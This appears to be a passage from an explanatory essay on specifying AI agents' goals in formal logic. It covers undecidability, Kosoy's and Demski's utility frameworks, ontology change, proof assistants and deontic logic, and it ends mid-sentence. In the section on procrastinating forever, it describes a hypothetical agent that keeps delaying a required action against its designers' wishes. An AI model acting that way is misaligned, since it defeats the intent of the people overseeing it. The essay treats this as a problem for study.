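Even a correctly stated goal may be undecidable. If the machine searches the standard axioms of second-order arithmetic instead, the goal is false, but those axioms can't prove it false. No algorithm can settle all such cases. For any program, we can imagine a universe in which the button is pressed when that program halts, so an algorithm that could evaluate the goal in all these universes would solve the halting problem.

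Rewriting the goal in second-order logic therefore corrects its meaning, but it may not change what the agent does, because the agent may still be unable to rule out a press.

### The procrastination paradox

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, addresses the problem by restricting which goals are allowed. Her *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* represents each universe as an infinite sequence of zeros and ones and weights these sequences by the universal prior. Some universes may be too large to encode this way, but Kosoy argues that we can ignore them because an agent's perceptions over any finite period fit into finitely many bits.

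Kosoy also requires utilities to be bounded. If they are unbounded but computable, programs of length k can produce histories whose utilities grow about as fast as the Busy Beaver function of k. The weights of these programs shrink only about as fast as 2^(−k), so the average is almost always infinite or undefined.

In Kosoy's button universe, digit n is 1 if the agent presses the button at moment n and 0 if it doesn't. The utility is 0 for the sequence 0000… and 1 for any sequence that contains a 1. This leads to the procrastination paradox: at each moment, the agent can reason that waiting won't lower its utility, because it can press the button later. If it always reasons this way, it never presses the button and gets a utility of 0.

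Kosoy blames the utility function. Consider the histories in which the button is pressed only at moment 0, only at moment 1, and so on:

1000…, 0100…, 0010…, 0001…

These histories approach 0000…, since they agree with it on more and more initial digits. Each has utility 1, but their limit, 0000…, has utility 0. Kosoy proposes allowing only upper semicontinuous utility functions, which never drop suddenly at a limit.

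Utility may jump upward in the limit. In one of Kosoy's examples, living for T years has utility 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ is a constant, and living forever has utility 2. If τ is 100 years, a life of 100 years has utility of about 0.63 and a life of 1,000 years about 0.99995. The extra reward for living forever gives the agent no reason to put off anything it needs to do at some finite time.

Kosoy says this condition resolves the paradox in the precise form Yudkowsky gave it in 2013, but leaves out the proof. The condition works by excluding the designer's goal, even though wanting something to happen eventually, without caring when, makes sense as a preference and can be stated in one line of second-order logic.

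A designer could replace the goal that the button be pressed at some moment with a goal that discounts later presses. Suppose a first press at moment n is worth 2^(−n), and never pressing is worth 0. The agent now has a reason to press at once, but it also prefers a 30% chance of a press at moment 0, with expected value 0.3, to a certain press at moment 2, worth 0.25. A designer who only wanted the button to be pressed would choose the certain press.

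### "As late as possible, but not never"

Some goals have a clear meaning but no computable utility function. Suppose a designer wants the button to be pressed as late as possible, but thinks that never pressing it is worst of all. Write u(n) for the utility of a first press at moment n, and u(never) for the utility of no press. Whatever numbers the designer chooses, they must satisfy

u(never) < u(0) < u(1) < u(2) < …

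A program can read only finitely many digits of an infinite history before it answers. To compute a utility function, it must be able to estimate the utility of any history as accurately as we ask. We can show that no program can do this here:

1. Let d be the difference between u(0) and u(never). Ask the program for the utility of 0000… with an error of less than d/3.
2. The program answers after reading some finite number of digits, m, all of which are zeros.
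3. Now give it a history in which the first press comes after those m digits. It reads the same zeros and gives the same answer.
4. The two utilities differ by more than d, so the answer can't be within d/3 of both.

The general principle behind this proof, which Kosoy states in a footnote, is that computable functions are continuous. The same proof shows that the original goal, with utility 1 for any press, has no computable utility function either. A program can confirm that the button has been pressed, but it can't establish from finitely many zeros that the button never will be.

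Another problem with "as late as possible, but not never" is that no history is best. For every press, the designer prefers a later one, so the agent can't choose an optimal plan. We could make the function continuous by giving "never" the value that u(n) approaches as n increases, but then never pressing would be the best outcome instead of the worst.

The discounted goal is computable. If the first m digits are zeros, the utility is at most 2^(−m), so a program can stop reading once this bound is small enough.

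### An expected utility that proofs cannot settle

In this example with invented numbers, an agent considers an action that could lead to any one of three possible universes. The agent's utility is 1 if the button is pressed at some finite time and 0 otherwise.

| Universe | Probability | Description | Can the agent decide the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | The button is pressed at moment 7 | It can prove that the goal is met |
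| B | 0.3 | The button is unpressed at the start and never changes | It can prove that the goal is not met |
| C | 0.2 | The button is pressed at moment 0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, and never otherwise | It can do neither |

If the goal is not met in universe C, the expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5. If it is met, the expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7. The agent's proofs establish only that the expected utility lies in the interval from 0.5 to 0.7. If a rival action has an expected utility of 0.6, the proofs don't determine which action is better.

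Under full semantics, the continuum hypothesis is either true or false, so the first action is worth 0.7 if it is true and 0.5 if it is false. If the agent gives the hypothesis a probability p, the expected utility is 0.5 + 0.2p, which is greater than 0.6 when p is greater than 0.5. Two logical inductors could settle on probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. One agent would value the action at 0.58 and reject it, while the other would value it at 0.62 and take it. Further computation wouldn't resolve the disagreement, so they would need a new axiom that both accepted.

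The result is different if the button in universe C is connected to the machine that searches the agent's axioms for a contradiction. If the machine ever pressed the button, the agent could prove it by simulating the machine up to that moment. So if the agent's axioms leave the goal undecided, the button is never pressed and the action is worth 0.5. The agent can't use this argument itself, because proving that its axioms leave something undecided would also prove them consistent.

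Dai asked Kosoy about a practical version of this problem. An AI may have to decide whether to spend resources looking for a fast algorithm for a large class of hard problems, without knowing whether the search program would ever halt. Kosoy answered that, with an upper semicontinuous utility function, the AI needs to know only whether the search will succeed within some finite time, because a later success wouldn't justify the resources spent. In the discounted button goal, for example, at most 2^(−1000) of utility is still at stake after 1,000 moments without a press, so it hardly matters whether the machine ever halts.

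Discounting doesn't help with universe C in the table, where the button is pressed immediately or not at all. Kosoy's framework instead gives each of the two possible histories, 1000… and 0000…, its own prior weight, because short programs generate both. The agent can then find out which universe it is in by looking at the button. This turns an unanswerable mathematical question into an ordinary factual one, but only because the framework doesn't treat "the universe whose button depends on the continuum hypothesis" as a separate possibility.

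### Recognising a goal in other universes

Kosoy's other example shows how a goal could match unintended universes even without nonstandard times. An agent in Conway's Game of Life wants as many gliders as possible, where a glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. If n(t) is the number of gliders at time t in the region the agent can influence, the agent's utility is the sum of β^t × n(t) over all times. The constant β is between 0 and 1, so later gliders count for less.

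This agent assumes that it lives in the Game of Life. To remove the assumption, Kosoy chooses an encoding that matches every possible history of the grid, including those that break the rules, with a binary sequence. The new utility function decodes any sequence into a grid history, rewards gliders among the cells that obey the rules, and subtracts a penalty for cells that don't.

A commenter asked whether the agent would recognise a Game of Life running on someone's computer. Kosoy replied that it would, because a program could generate our universe, extract the states of the cells from the computer's memory, and print them in the right format. The extraction step is short, so the resulting sequence has substantial weight.

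Another commenter objected that the encoding could itself contain a goal. For example, someone could choose an encoding that produces gliders only when the universe has some silly property, and the agent would then care about that property. Kosoy answered that changing the encoding changes the weights by at most a factor of roughly 2^K, where K is the length of the encoding's shortest description in bits. Changing the computer used to define the universal prior has a similar effect.

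The commenter still had a serious objection, that evidence can't correct a utility function the way it can correct a prior. A predictor with a bad prior learns from its observations after a limited number of mistakes, but an agent with a bad encoding can observe its universe perfectly and still pursue the wrong thing. Kosoy's reply limits how arbitrary the choice of encoding is, but with a 100-bit encoding the factor could still be 2^100, or about 10^30, so the designer still has to choose the encoding well.

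### Tarski's limit on stating values

Dai's objection to formal value specifications begins with Tarski's theorem. Each part of the mathematics Dai cares about may be expressible in some formal theory, but no single theory can express all of it. A utility function written in one theory will therefore omit some of it.

In *One More Problem* (2013), Demski draws the general lesson that no logic can express its own semantics. Suppose a designer wants a display with one light for every sentence of second-order arithmetic, where each light is on exactly when its sentence is true. Second-order arithmetic can't state this goal, for the same reason it can't describe the aliens' device that labels all its sentences. Third-order arithmetic can state the goal, but not the corresponding goal for a display of its own truths.

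When Dai raised the problem on LessWrong, one reader asked why a single theory wouldn't be enough. Another thought Dai was claiming to care about a great deal of mathematics. Morse–Kelley set theory, for example, describes classes as well as sets, and it can define truth for statements about sets. On this reading, Dai cares about everything such a theory describes, including classes, and would want a stronger theory at every later stage too.

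A designer can state goals about buttons, lamps and people without a truth predicate for the whole language. The limit matters to a designer who cares about mathematical truth in general, or who isn't sure what they care about and doesn't want to leave that out.

Giving the agent a better theory of truth may not solve the problem, because logicians have no system for truth that is as widely accepted as ZFC is for sets. ZFC avoids the known paradoxes and permits ordinary reasoning. *Infinitesimally False* proposes changing the logic. It starts from Łukasiewicz logic, which allows truth values between true and false, and adds values that are infinitesimally close to one another. A designer who stated a goal in such a logic would also have to decide how much utility to give a universe in which the goal is only partly true.

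The commenter who wanted an AI to be able to consider beings in enormous infinite sets also worried that an AI can't pursue or reject a goal on its merits if it can't state the goal. But a language that can describe those sets would also let the AI state many more questions like the continuum hypothesis that it couldn't answer.

### Should the agent's language include only computable universes?

Kosoy would avoid much of this difficulty by holding that only computable objects exist fundamentally. On this view, uncomputable objects are imaginary structures that arise when we manipulate mathematical symbols. Dai objected that the universal prior then gives an agent no reason to care about uncomputable universes. Defining the prior with a computer that can consult a halting oracle would include some of them, but Dai knew of no way to make an agent care about all possible mathematical structures.

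Kosoy replied with a theorem about evidence. Call an infinite sequence x testable if a program can read any sequence and keep revising its probability that the sequence is x, so that the probability approaches 1 if it is x and 0 if it isn't. Kosoy stated that every testable sequence is computable and offered to supply the proof. One proof goes as follows:

1. After some stage N, the program's probability for x always stays above 1/2. For every other sequence, the probability eventually falls below 1/2.
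2. To find the first k digits of x, consider all 2^k possible beginnings. For each wrong one, every way of continuing it fails the test at some stage after N.
3. By a compactness argument, a finite search is enough to show that all the continuations of a wrong beginning fail. We can therefore eliminate the wrong beginnings one at a time until only the correct one is left.

We can therefore turn a program that tests for x into one that generates x. So no program can learn to recognise an uncomputable history in this sense, even with unlimited data.

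The theorem is a good reason not to expect evidence to confirm that a universe is uncomputable. It is a weaker reason to leave such universes out of an agent's values, because people can care about things they could never confirm. For example, the designer wants the button to be pressed at some time, but no amount of watching an unpressed button would show that this goal has failed.

Kosoy saw Dai's concern as part of a wider problem. Human reasoning doesn't rest on a well-defined set of formal assumptions, but an AI's apparently will, so something will be lost when people hand over control. Dai agreed in general but wanted much stronger arguments before anyone built an AI on the assumption that uncomputable structures aren't real. Many mathematicians believe the uncomputable structures they study are real, and if they are right, such an AI might be unable to reason its way out of that assumption.

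## Do an agent's values have to be defined over complete universes?

Dai and Kosoy disagree about which universes an agent should care about, but both define its values over complete universes. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (April 2020), Demski argued that an agent doesn't need complete universes and could attach a value directly to a statement such as "someone presses the button".

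### The view Demski rejects

Demski calls his target reductive utility. It combines three claims:

- The possibilities an agent considers are complete physical configurations of the universe, down to its quarks or strings.
- The agent's preferences are a utility function that gives each configuration a number.
- A program can compute that function as accurately as we ask.

Demski's first objection is about vocabulary. If a designer cares about beauty and the universe is made of quarks, the utility function has to include a detector that finds beauty in arrangements of quarks. But an agent infers both quarks and chairs from its experience, so he gives them equal standing.

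His second objection is that the third claim excludes reasonable preferences. In his version of the procrastination paradox, pressing the button at any time is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. As with the earlier button goal, no program can compute this utility from a day-by-day history.

The objections can be separated, since someone could keep utilities over complete universes but give up computability. Demski later admitted that he had bundled the claims into a "false dichotomy for illustration". One reader, Daniel Filan, found the combined view very tempting until he reached Demski's alternative.

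### The Jeffrey–Bolker framework

That alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who published it in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who proved its main theorem soon afterwards. Its basic objects are propositions, which we can combine with "and", "or" and "not". Every proposition that the agent considers possible has a probability P and a value V, which measures how welcome the news would be that the proposition is true. If A and B can't both be true, then

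V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For example, let A be "someone first presses the button today", with probability 0.3 and value 10. Let B be "someone first presses it later", with probability 0.1 and value 2. The value of "A or B" is (3 + 0.2)/0.4 = 8. This is closer to 10 than to 2 because A is three times as likely as B.

We can divide B further. Suppose a first press tomorrow has probability 0.06 and value 3, and a first press after tomorrow has probability 0.04 and value 0.5. Their weighted average is (0.18 + 0.02)/0.1 = 2, which is the value of B. Under reductive utility, this division would end at complete universes, whose utilities determine all the other values. Jeffrey's rule requires only that the values at different levels agree. Bolker's theorem even assumes that the division never ends, so no proposition describes a complete universe. The reason for this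 assumption is that we can always split a proposition according to how some coin would land if tossed.

The best-known rival is the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which separates states of the world from the outcomes an agent cares about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Savage's outcomes must include everything that affects their value. If lemonade is better on hot days, one outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But the theory also requires the agent to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including one that assigns "I drink lemonade in hot weather" to a state in which the weather is cold.

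In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) prefer Jeffrey's framework partly because it doesn't require an agent to rank things it believes are impossible. The framework also treats propositions about the agent's own choices and beliefs like any others, which suits an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

A drawback is that an agent's preferences don't determine its beliefs. Suppose rain has probability 0.4 and value 3, and no rain has probability 0.6 and value −2. Multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 + 0.2V, where V is its value, and dividing its value by the same factor gives rain probability 0.64 and value 1.875, and no rain probability 0.36 and value about −3.33. As long as every original value is above −5, the new numbers satisfy the same rules and rank all propositions in the same order, but rain is now more likely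 than not. An observer couldn't tell from the agent's preferences which numbers it uses. This matters less to a designer who specifies both probabilities and values.

### Why the agent no longer needs a categorical theory

In the earlier formal models, a description satisfied by two universes with different utilities left the universe's utility undetermined. In Jeffrey's framework, such a description still has a value. For example, suppose the agent thinks that, if the first-order lamp axioms that allow extra moments are true, there is a 90% chance that the lamp is always off, which is worth 1, and a 10% chance that it is on at some extra moment, which is worth 0. The proposition that the axioms are true then has value 0.9, and the agent doesn't need a second-order theory that singles out one universe.

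The same approach lets the agent handle Demski's button. In his example, the agent assigns a probability of 2^(−(t+1)) to a press on day t, counting from day 1, and 1/2 to "never". After n days without a press, the probability of a later press is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). The expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day and about −7.8 after three. Pressing now is worth 10, so the agent presses at once, without ever having to evaluate an infinite history.

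Kosoy doubted that such calculations are usually possible. In a review of the essay, she imagined choosing a program at random by tossing coins, with the button pressed on round n if the program halts after n steps. We can compute the probability of a press on round n by running the possible programs for n steps. But no program can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed, because this is Chaitin's constant, the chance that a random program halts. Running the programs for longer gives better lower bounds on this probability, but we can't tell how close they are to the true value.

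This is a good objection to the idea that valuing propositions makes uncomputable goals easy. Demski's full proposal relies on logical induction, which replaces exact expectations with market prices. The prices can adjust as the lower bounds improve, but, as described earlier, thinking for longer may never correct them.

### What two agents mean by "ever"

A proposition's value also depends on the agent's beliefs. If the probability of a first press today falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in the earlier example, the value of a press at some time falls from 8 to 6, even though the agent's tastes haven't changed. A designer who specifies the value as 8 has therefore combined a goal with a forecast. Alex Mennen, another commenter, made the related criticism that an event can include both very good and very bad possibilities, so we can't judge it without a probability distribution over them, and that people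 sometimes change their probabilities just by thinking.

A second loss concerns infinity. Suppose two agents both assign a value of 10 and a probability of 1/2 to "the button is pressed at some time". Their beliefs about when the first press will happen are as follows.

| First press | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moment 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Moment 1 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Moment 2 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Total over all the ordinary moments | 1/2 | 1/4 |
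| "At some time" | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Agent 2 allows for nonstandard time, assigning its remaining probability of 1/4 to a press that happens at some time but at no ordinary moment. Agent 1's beliefs are countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of incompatible alternatives is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Demski doesn't mind if beliefs lack this property, because an agent can't enforce it by checking finitely many beliefs. Savage's theory doesn't require it either. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference paper, examines cases where an event with positive probability divides into an infinite sequence of events that each have probability zero.

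Bolker's theorem is stricter because it assumes that every infinite collection of propositions has a disjunction, a proposition that is true if at least one of them is. Even so, the axioms don't require the agent's sentence "at some time" to stand for the disjunction of "at moment 0", "at moment 1" and so on. Under full semantics, the second-order definition of a finite number of steps would rule out agent 2's reading, although the agent's proof rules would still allow it.

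### Can we put the universes back?

Mennen also pointed out that complete universes can be recovered from propositions. He suggested completing the algebra of propositions and taking its smallest elements, but if every proposition can be divided, the completed algebra has no smallest elements either. Universes can instead be recovered as ultrafilters, each of which marks every proposition true or false so that no finite number of these choices conflict. Demski had heard that ultrafilters were needed to convert his framework back into one with universes. Their existence generally depends on a form of the axiom of choice, so they don't give an agent anything it can compute with.

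Some of the recovered universes are unwanted. As in the earlier compactness argument about the button, some ultrafilter makes "the button is pressed at some time" true and "the button is pressed at moment n" false for every n.

Demski ran into the same problem when he considered encoding histories differently. Suppose we add a digit at the front that is 1 if anyone ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. A program can now compute the utility by reading one digit. But the code also contains the string 1000…, which matches no real history because its first digit indicates a press and the remaining digits contain none. He challenged critics to find a code that makes the utility computable, covers every history and has no invalid strings.

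Another commenter thought Demski had chosen a bad set of possibilities. If only one button matters, the commenter argued, we can use two worlds, "pressed" and "not pressed", and the utility function is trivial. Demski answered that the agent observes one day at a time, so two worlds are too few to represent what it sees. He also asked how the commenter would handle an agent that cares about each day's events as well as the button. He eventually conceded that he had not made much of a case against utility functions in general, and had shown only that there was a plausibly more useful alternative to one view that includes them. Any ordinary combination of probabilities and utilities can be converted into Jeffrey's framework by taking expected values, apart from a technical condition that later work relaxes.

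John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, questioned the computability requirement on different grounds. He argued that a general can see that a move improves the chance of victory without calculating that chance, and that nobody needs to decide how to spend a $100 bill before picking it up. Demski replied that game-playing systems such as AlphaGo also rely on learned estimates, but they learn them from feedback, which requires computing the true utility at some point. This explains well why computability seems natural for games, where every match ends, but it gives no method for learning from a goal whose failure would take forever to observe.

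### When an agent procrastinates forever

Agent 2's reading of "at some time" could affect what an agent does. If each day's delay brings a small benefit, an agent based on logical induction may keep expecting to press the button later, and so never press it. Demski compares this expectation to believing in nonstandard numbers, since it is false but logically consistent. He regards this behavior as an alignment problem, because the people who built the agent might strongly object.

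Kosoy thought preferences of this kind were strange and poorly motivated, partly because they may leave an agent with no best policy. Demski wanted to allow as many coherent preferences as possible, to avoid ruling out some that people actually have. Instead of requiring a best policy, he hoped to prove a limit on the agent's losses. He also suggested relying on human judgement, arguing that if people look at the agent's behaviour and tell it to press the button now, the agent is misaligned and its method of learning values should account for that response. This is a reasonable way to correct a particular delay, but people can't watch forever, so they can't confirm that the agent means the same thing by "ever" as they do.

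### The ontology problem

Demski's objection about quarks is part of a wider problem. An agent's ontology is its account of what the world contains. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asked what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its ontology with a better one. For example, a designer might define temperature by the movement of atoms and tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new description of the room may not mention atoms, and the goal would then have no clear meaning.

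de Blanc tested a method of translation on a small example. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells.

The method looks for two translations between the old and new cells, one in each direction. Each translation may send a cell to several cells with different probabilities. With a good pair, either model can be used to predict the other's movements and observations, and a search program adjusts the translations to reduce the prediction errors. In the best of ten runs, each new end cell matched the old cell at the same end, the second new cell matched the second old one, the fourth new cell matched the third old one, and the middle cell matched the second and third old ones at about 50% each.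 The right end therefore keeps utility 1, and the other cells get 0. If the goal had been to stand in the second old cell, the new utilities would have been about 0, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.

de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and takes too much computation for large ones.

A more expressive logic wouldn't remove the need for a translation. Even a categorical theory of the four-cell corridor is false of a corridor with five cells. "The last cell" and "the fourth cell from the left" are the same cell in the old corridor but different cells in the new one. First-order logic can already state both definitions, and although second-order logic can state more definitions, it doesn't determine which one the designer would want to keep.

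Jeffrey's framework helps by letting the agent keep the proposition "the room is warm" and its value while adding propositions about quantum fields. But the agent still has to learn which arrangements of fields make the room warm. Kosoy considered the framework a hint of a solution at best, because Demski hadn't specified the language of the propositions or how their values should change with evidence.

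Kosoy also thought a utility function could still apply after the agent's ontology changed. A designer could define utility in everyday terms, using a model of what counts as a person, and the agent could learn detailed physics as a refinement of that model. She later developed a theory along these lines, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which replaces ordinary expected values with ones that allow for a range of probability distributions. She acknowledged that it has caveats, mainly a condition called the monotonicity principle.

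Demski replied that people switch between ontologies that don't fit together. In one view of economics, individuals value only their own pleasure. In what he called the hippie ontology, people have good or bad energy and can be on the same wavelength. Reconciling the values in these two views takes philosophical work that might never end. Kosoy saw no reason for a theory of ideal agents to reconcile them. An AI could instead learn how human preferences change over time. Her approach gives a designer a more definite starting point, but it requires the everyday concepts to remain usable as the agent's knowledge grows.

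### Which sentences count as propositions?

An agent that values propositions needs to know which sentences express them. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* illustrated this with a seven-day experiment. Each day, someone chooses between two envelopes, one of which contains $100, and then forgets the choice. The money is placed at random on the first day. After that, it goes in the envelope the person didn't choose the day before. Someone who gives "the money is in envelope 1 today" a probability of 1/2 each day, and always chooses envelope 1, expects to win $350 over the week. The true average for the week is $50, because only the first day's choice can win.

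The commenter concluded that the sentence has no proper probability, since "today" refers to different days within one experiment. Herrmann and colleagues answered that the sentence first needs a precise meaning, and that formal methods can supply one. Either way, we still need an exact language if we give up complete universes.

### Translation and trust between agents

Demski's later work looks at how agents with different concepts could understand each other. His *Condensation* (November 2025) explains a theory by Sam Eisenstat, another agent-foundations researcher, using the example of an information desk where clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations,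 so it makes sense to put those in a shared notebook.

Eisenstat proved that if two people organise the answers to the same questions almost perfectly in this sense, their notebooks approximately correspond, so they can translate between their concepts. New concepts don't have to be definable in terms of the old ones, which makes the theory relevant to changes of ontology. But an almost perfect arrangement doesn't always exist, and the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. It also assumes that both people start with the same questions. If those questions are only about what happens on particular days, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two people share a concept of "ever".

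Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* uses complete worlds again, this time as records of what happened in a decision problem. If the agent's beliefs aren't built from worlds, these records can be ultrafilters. The essay is neutral between Savage's framework and Jeffrey's. Demski wants to let the set of propositions change from one decision to the next, which he considers important for modelling trust between humans and AIs. According to his profile at MATS, a research mentoring programme, he is now studying such trust with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing AI progress. He asks when one should trust the other.

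## What has been done with higher-order logic and formal value specifications in practice?

Mathematicians already use programs called proof assistants to check higher-order statements. The user states a theorem in a formal language and builds a proof, which the program checks step by step. Two of the best-known proof assistants are Isabelle/HOL and Lean. Isabelle/HOL uses a version of Church's theory of types, the logic behind the uncomputable prior described earlier. Lean uses a richer theory, in which a type can depend on a particular object, as the type "lists of length n" depends on the number n.

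### How a proof assistant handles "every property"

In Lean, second-order induction looks much as it did for the lamp universe:

∀ X : ℕ → Prop, X 0 → (∀ n, X n → X (n + 1)) → ∀ n, X n.

The type ℕ → Prop contains the functions that assign a proposition to each whole number, so X ranges over properties of whole numbers. To prove that a lamp is always off, a user substitutes "the lamp is off at moment n" for X n, then proves that this holds at 0 and that if it holds at one moment, it holds at the next. Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, checks that every step follows one of a fixed set of rules, without going through the properties one by one.

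The proof rules are the same under full and Henkin semantics. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) adopts Henkin semantics for its work in Isabelle/HOL, which is safe because whatever the rules prove also holds under full semantics. Counterexamples need more care, because a Henkin model in which a sentence fails may not be a full model. This has not caused trouble in practice, since the tools that search for counterexamples return finite models, where the two semantics agree.

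Like any fixed set of rules, Lean's rules are incomplete under full semantics. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's theory is consistent exactly when ZFC plus n inaccessible cardinals is consistent for every finite n. Lean's theory is therefore very strong, but if it is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis.

### How much has incompleteness mattered?

It has mattered very little for the questions mathematicians usually ask. The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is about how sharply waves can focus. It implies that even if a wave focuses intensely at one moment, it is much less concentrated on average over time. The conjecture covers every possible initial wave, and a wave is a function on continuous space, so it quantifies over functions as well as points.

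OpenAI's models found a proof for all dimensions on October 18, 2026, and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. The company published both that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also proves the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. Lean's rules were enough to prove these results, although Gödel's theorem guarantees that they can't prove every truth.

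Other recent results support the same conclusion. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an earlier release, in which OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. Of these results, OpenAI counts 63% as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The model's failures don't measure incompleteness, because a search can miss a proof that exists.

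Translating known mathematics into Lean has also become fast. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a group of Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and by November the same job took 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is tens of thousands of pages long, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

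People chose these questions because they expected an answer. A designer whose goals concern lamps and buttons at particular times can probably expect answers too, but there is less reason to expect them if the goals depend on whether arbitrary machines ever halt, or on very large infinite sets.

For stating values, a more important limit is that proof assistants can't check whether a formal statement means what was intended. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI released ten results that its model had also formalised in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* confirms that the main files contain no unfinished steps and use only Lean's three standard axioms. But a person still has to judge whether each Lean statement means the same as the original conjecture, because the kernel checks only the statement as written. If the meanings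 differ, the result is a true theorem about something else, and Lean gives no error message.

Leech and colleagues pointed out that people still had to compare statements after the larger release. Mathematicians can do this because they have a published conjecture to compare with the Lean version, but a designer who formalises human values has no agreed original to check against.

### Obligations as sets of possible worlds

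LogiKEy, a framework by Benzmüller and colleagues, is one of the most thorough attempts to express ethical and legal rules in higher-order logic. They imagine an AI system in which a planner, which could be a neural network, proposes an action, and a separate reasoner checks it against explicit rules before the system carries it out.

The rules need a deontic logic (a logic of obligation and permission), and philosophers disagree about which one is right. LogiKEy translates each candidate into higher-order logic so that existing theorem provers can handle all of them. Writing a new prover for each one would take a lot of work.

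The translation treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds. "The data are erased" becomes the function that gives "true" for each world in which the data are erased and "false" for the others. In the simplest case, "necessarily p" becomes

λw. ∀v p(v),

where "λw." means "the function that takes a world w and returns what follows". In English, "necessarily p" is true at a world w if p is true at every world v. Many logics consider only the worlds that are possible from the standpoint of w. Their version is λw. ∀v (R(w, v) → p(v)), where R(w, v) means that v is possible from w.

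Both formulas are first-order because their quantifiers range over worlds, which are objects in the domain. A principle that covers every proposition, such as "for every p, p and its negation are not both obligatory", uses a second-order quantifier because each p is a set of worlds.

For obligations, LogiKEy can use a logic called system E, devised by the Swedish philosopher Lennart Åqvist, which adds a relation v ≽ u, meaning that world v is at least as good as world u. "Given p, q is obligatory" is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds:

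∀v [ ( p(v) ∧ ∀u (p(u) → v ≽ u) ) → q(v) ].

Benzmüller and colleagues test this with an example based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. A company must process personal data lawfully. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase that data. A separate agreement with the customer requires the company to keep data it has processed lawfully. The company has in fact processed Peter's data unlawfully.

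These statements seem consistent, but in standard deontic logic they lead to a contradiction:

1. The company ought to process the data lawfully, and it ought to be the case that lawfully processed data are kept. So the company ought to keep the data.
2. The company has processed the data unlawfully, so it ought to erase them.
3. Standard deontic logic doesn't allow an obligation to keep the data and an obligation to erase them.

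Since a contradiction implies everything, the theorem prover also derived an obligation to kill someone called Mary. When the researchers repeated the test in system E, their model finder found a model of all the statements and a counterexample to the obligation.

A ranking of four worlds shows how system E avoids the contradiction.

| Rank | Processing | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Lawful | Kept |
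| 2 | Lawful | Erased |
| 3 | Unlawful | Erased |
| 4 (worst) | Unlawful | Kept |

In the best world overall, the processing is lawful. In the best world with lawful processing, the company keeps the data, and in the best world with unlawful processing, it erases the data. All three rules are therefore true, whichever world is actual. The designer still has to make sure that the system applies the right condition. If the processing was unlawful but the system uses only the best world overall, it will conclude that the company should keep the data.

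### A machine-checked argument for rights

David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used the same approach on a much more ambitious theory, the philosopher Alan Gewirth's principle of generic consistency. It holds that every agent who acts for purposes has a right to freedom and well-being. Gewirth argues from the agent's own point of view:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
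2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
3. I therefore have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
4. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

Isabelle/HOL checked a detailed version of this argument from start to finish, and its automated tools helped find and repair some minor faults in Gewirth's reasoning. The formal version uses higher-order logic because one axiom quantifies over purposes, which are properties. The axiom is that, for every purpose P and every agent a, a needs freedom and well-being to achieve P.

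The check shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but philosophers mostly dispute the step from "I need this" to "others ought not to take it from me". The formal version makes this step using axioms about goodness and obligation, which a critic can reject. "Good" and "freedom and well-being" are also undefined symbols, and the axioms only partly fix their meaning. A robot using this theory would need some other way to recognise a loss of freedom.

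LogiKEy's worlds are much simpler than the universes in Dai's or Kosoy's proposals. Each is a point at which certain propositions are true or false, and system E does not require a world to have moments, places or laws of physics. A designer could add these in higher-order logic, but the tools would become less useful. Benzmüller and colleagues report that their model finders, which search only finite models, did not work on a logic of action over time because all its models are infinite. Any theory of unending time also has only infinite models, so the finders would fail on it too.

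### Two attempts to write down a whole goal

LogiKEy formalises particular rules and theories. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, which Ku released in 2019, attempts to define everything an AI should want. The specification is written as set-theoretic program code and assumes unlimited computing power. It also assumes a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the human brains in it. The code then works out a goal in several steps:

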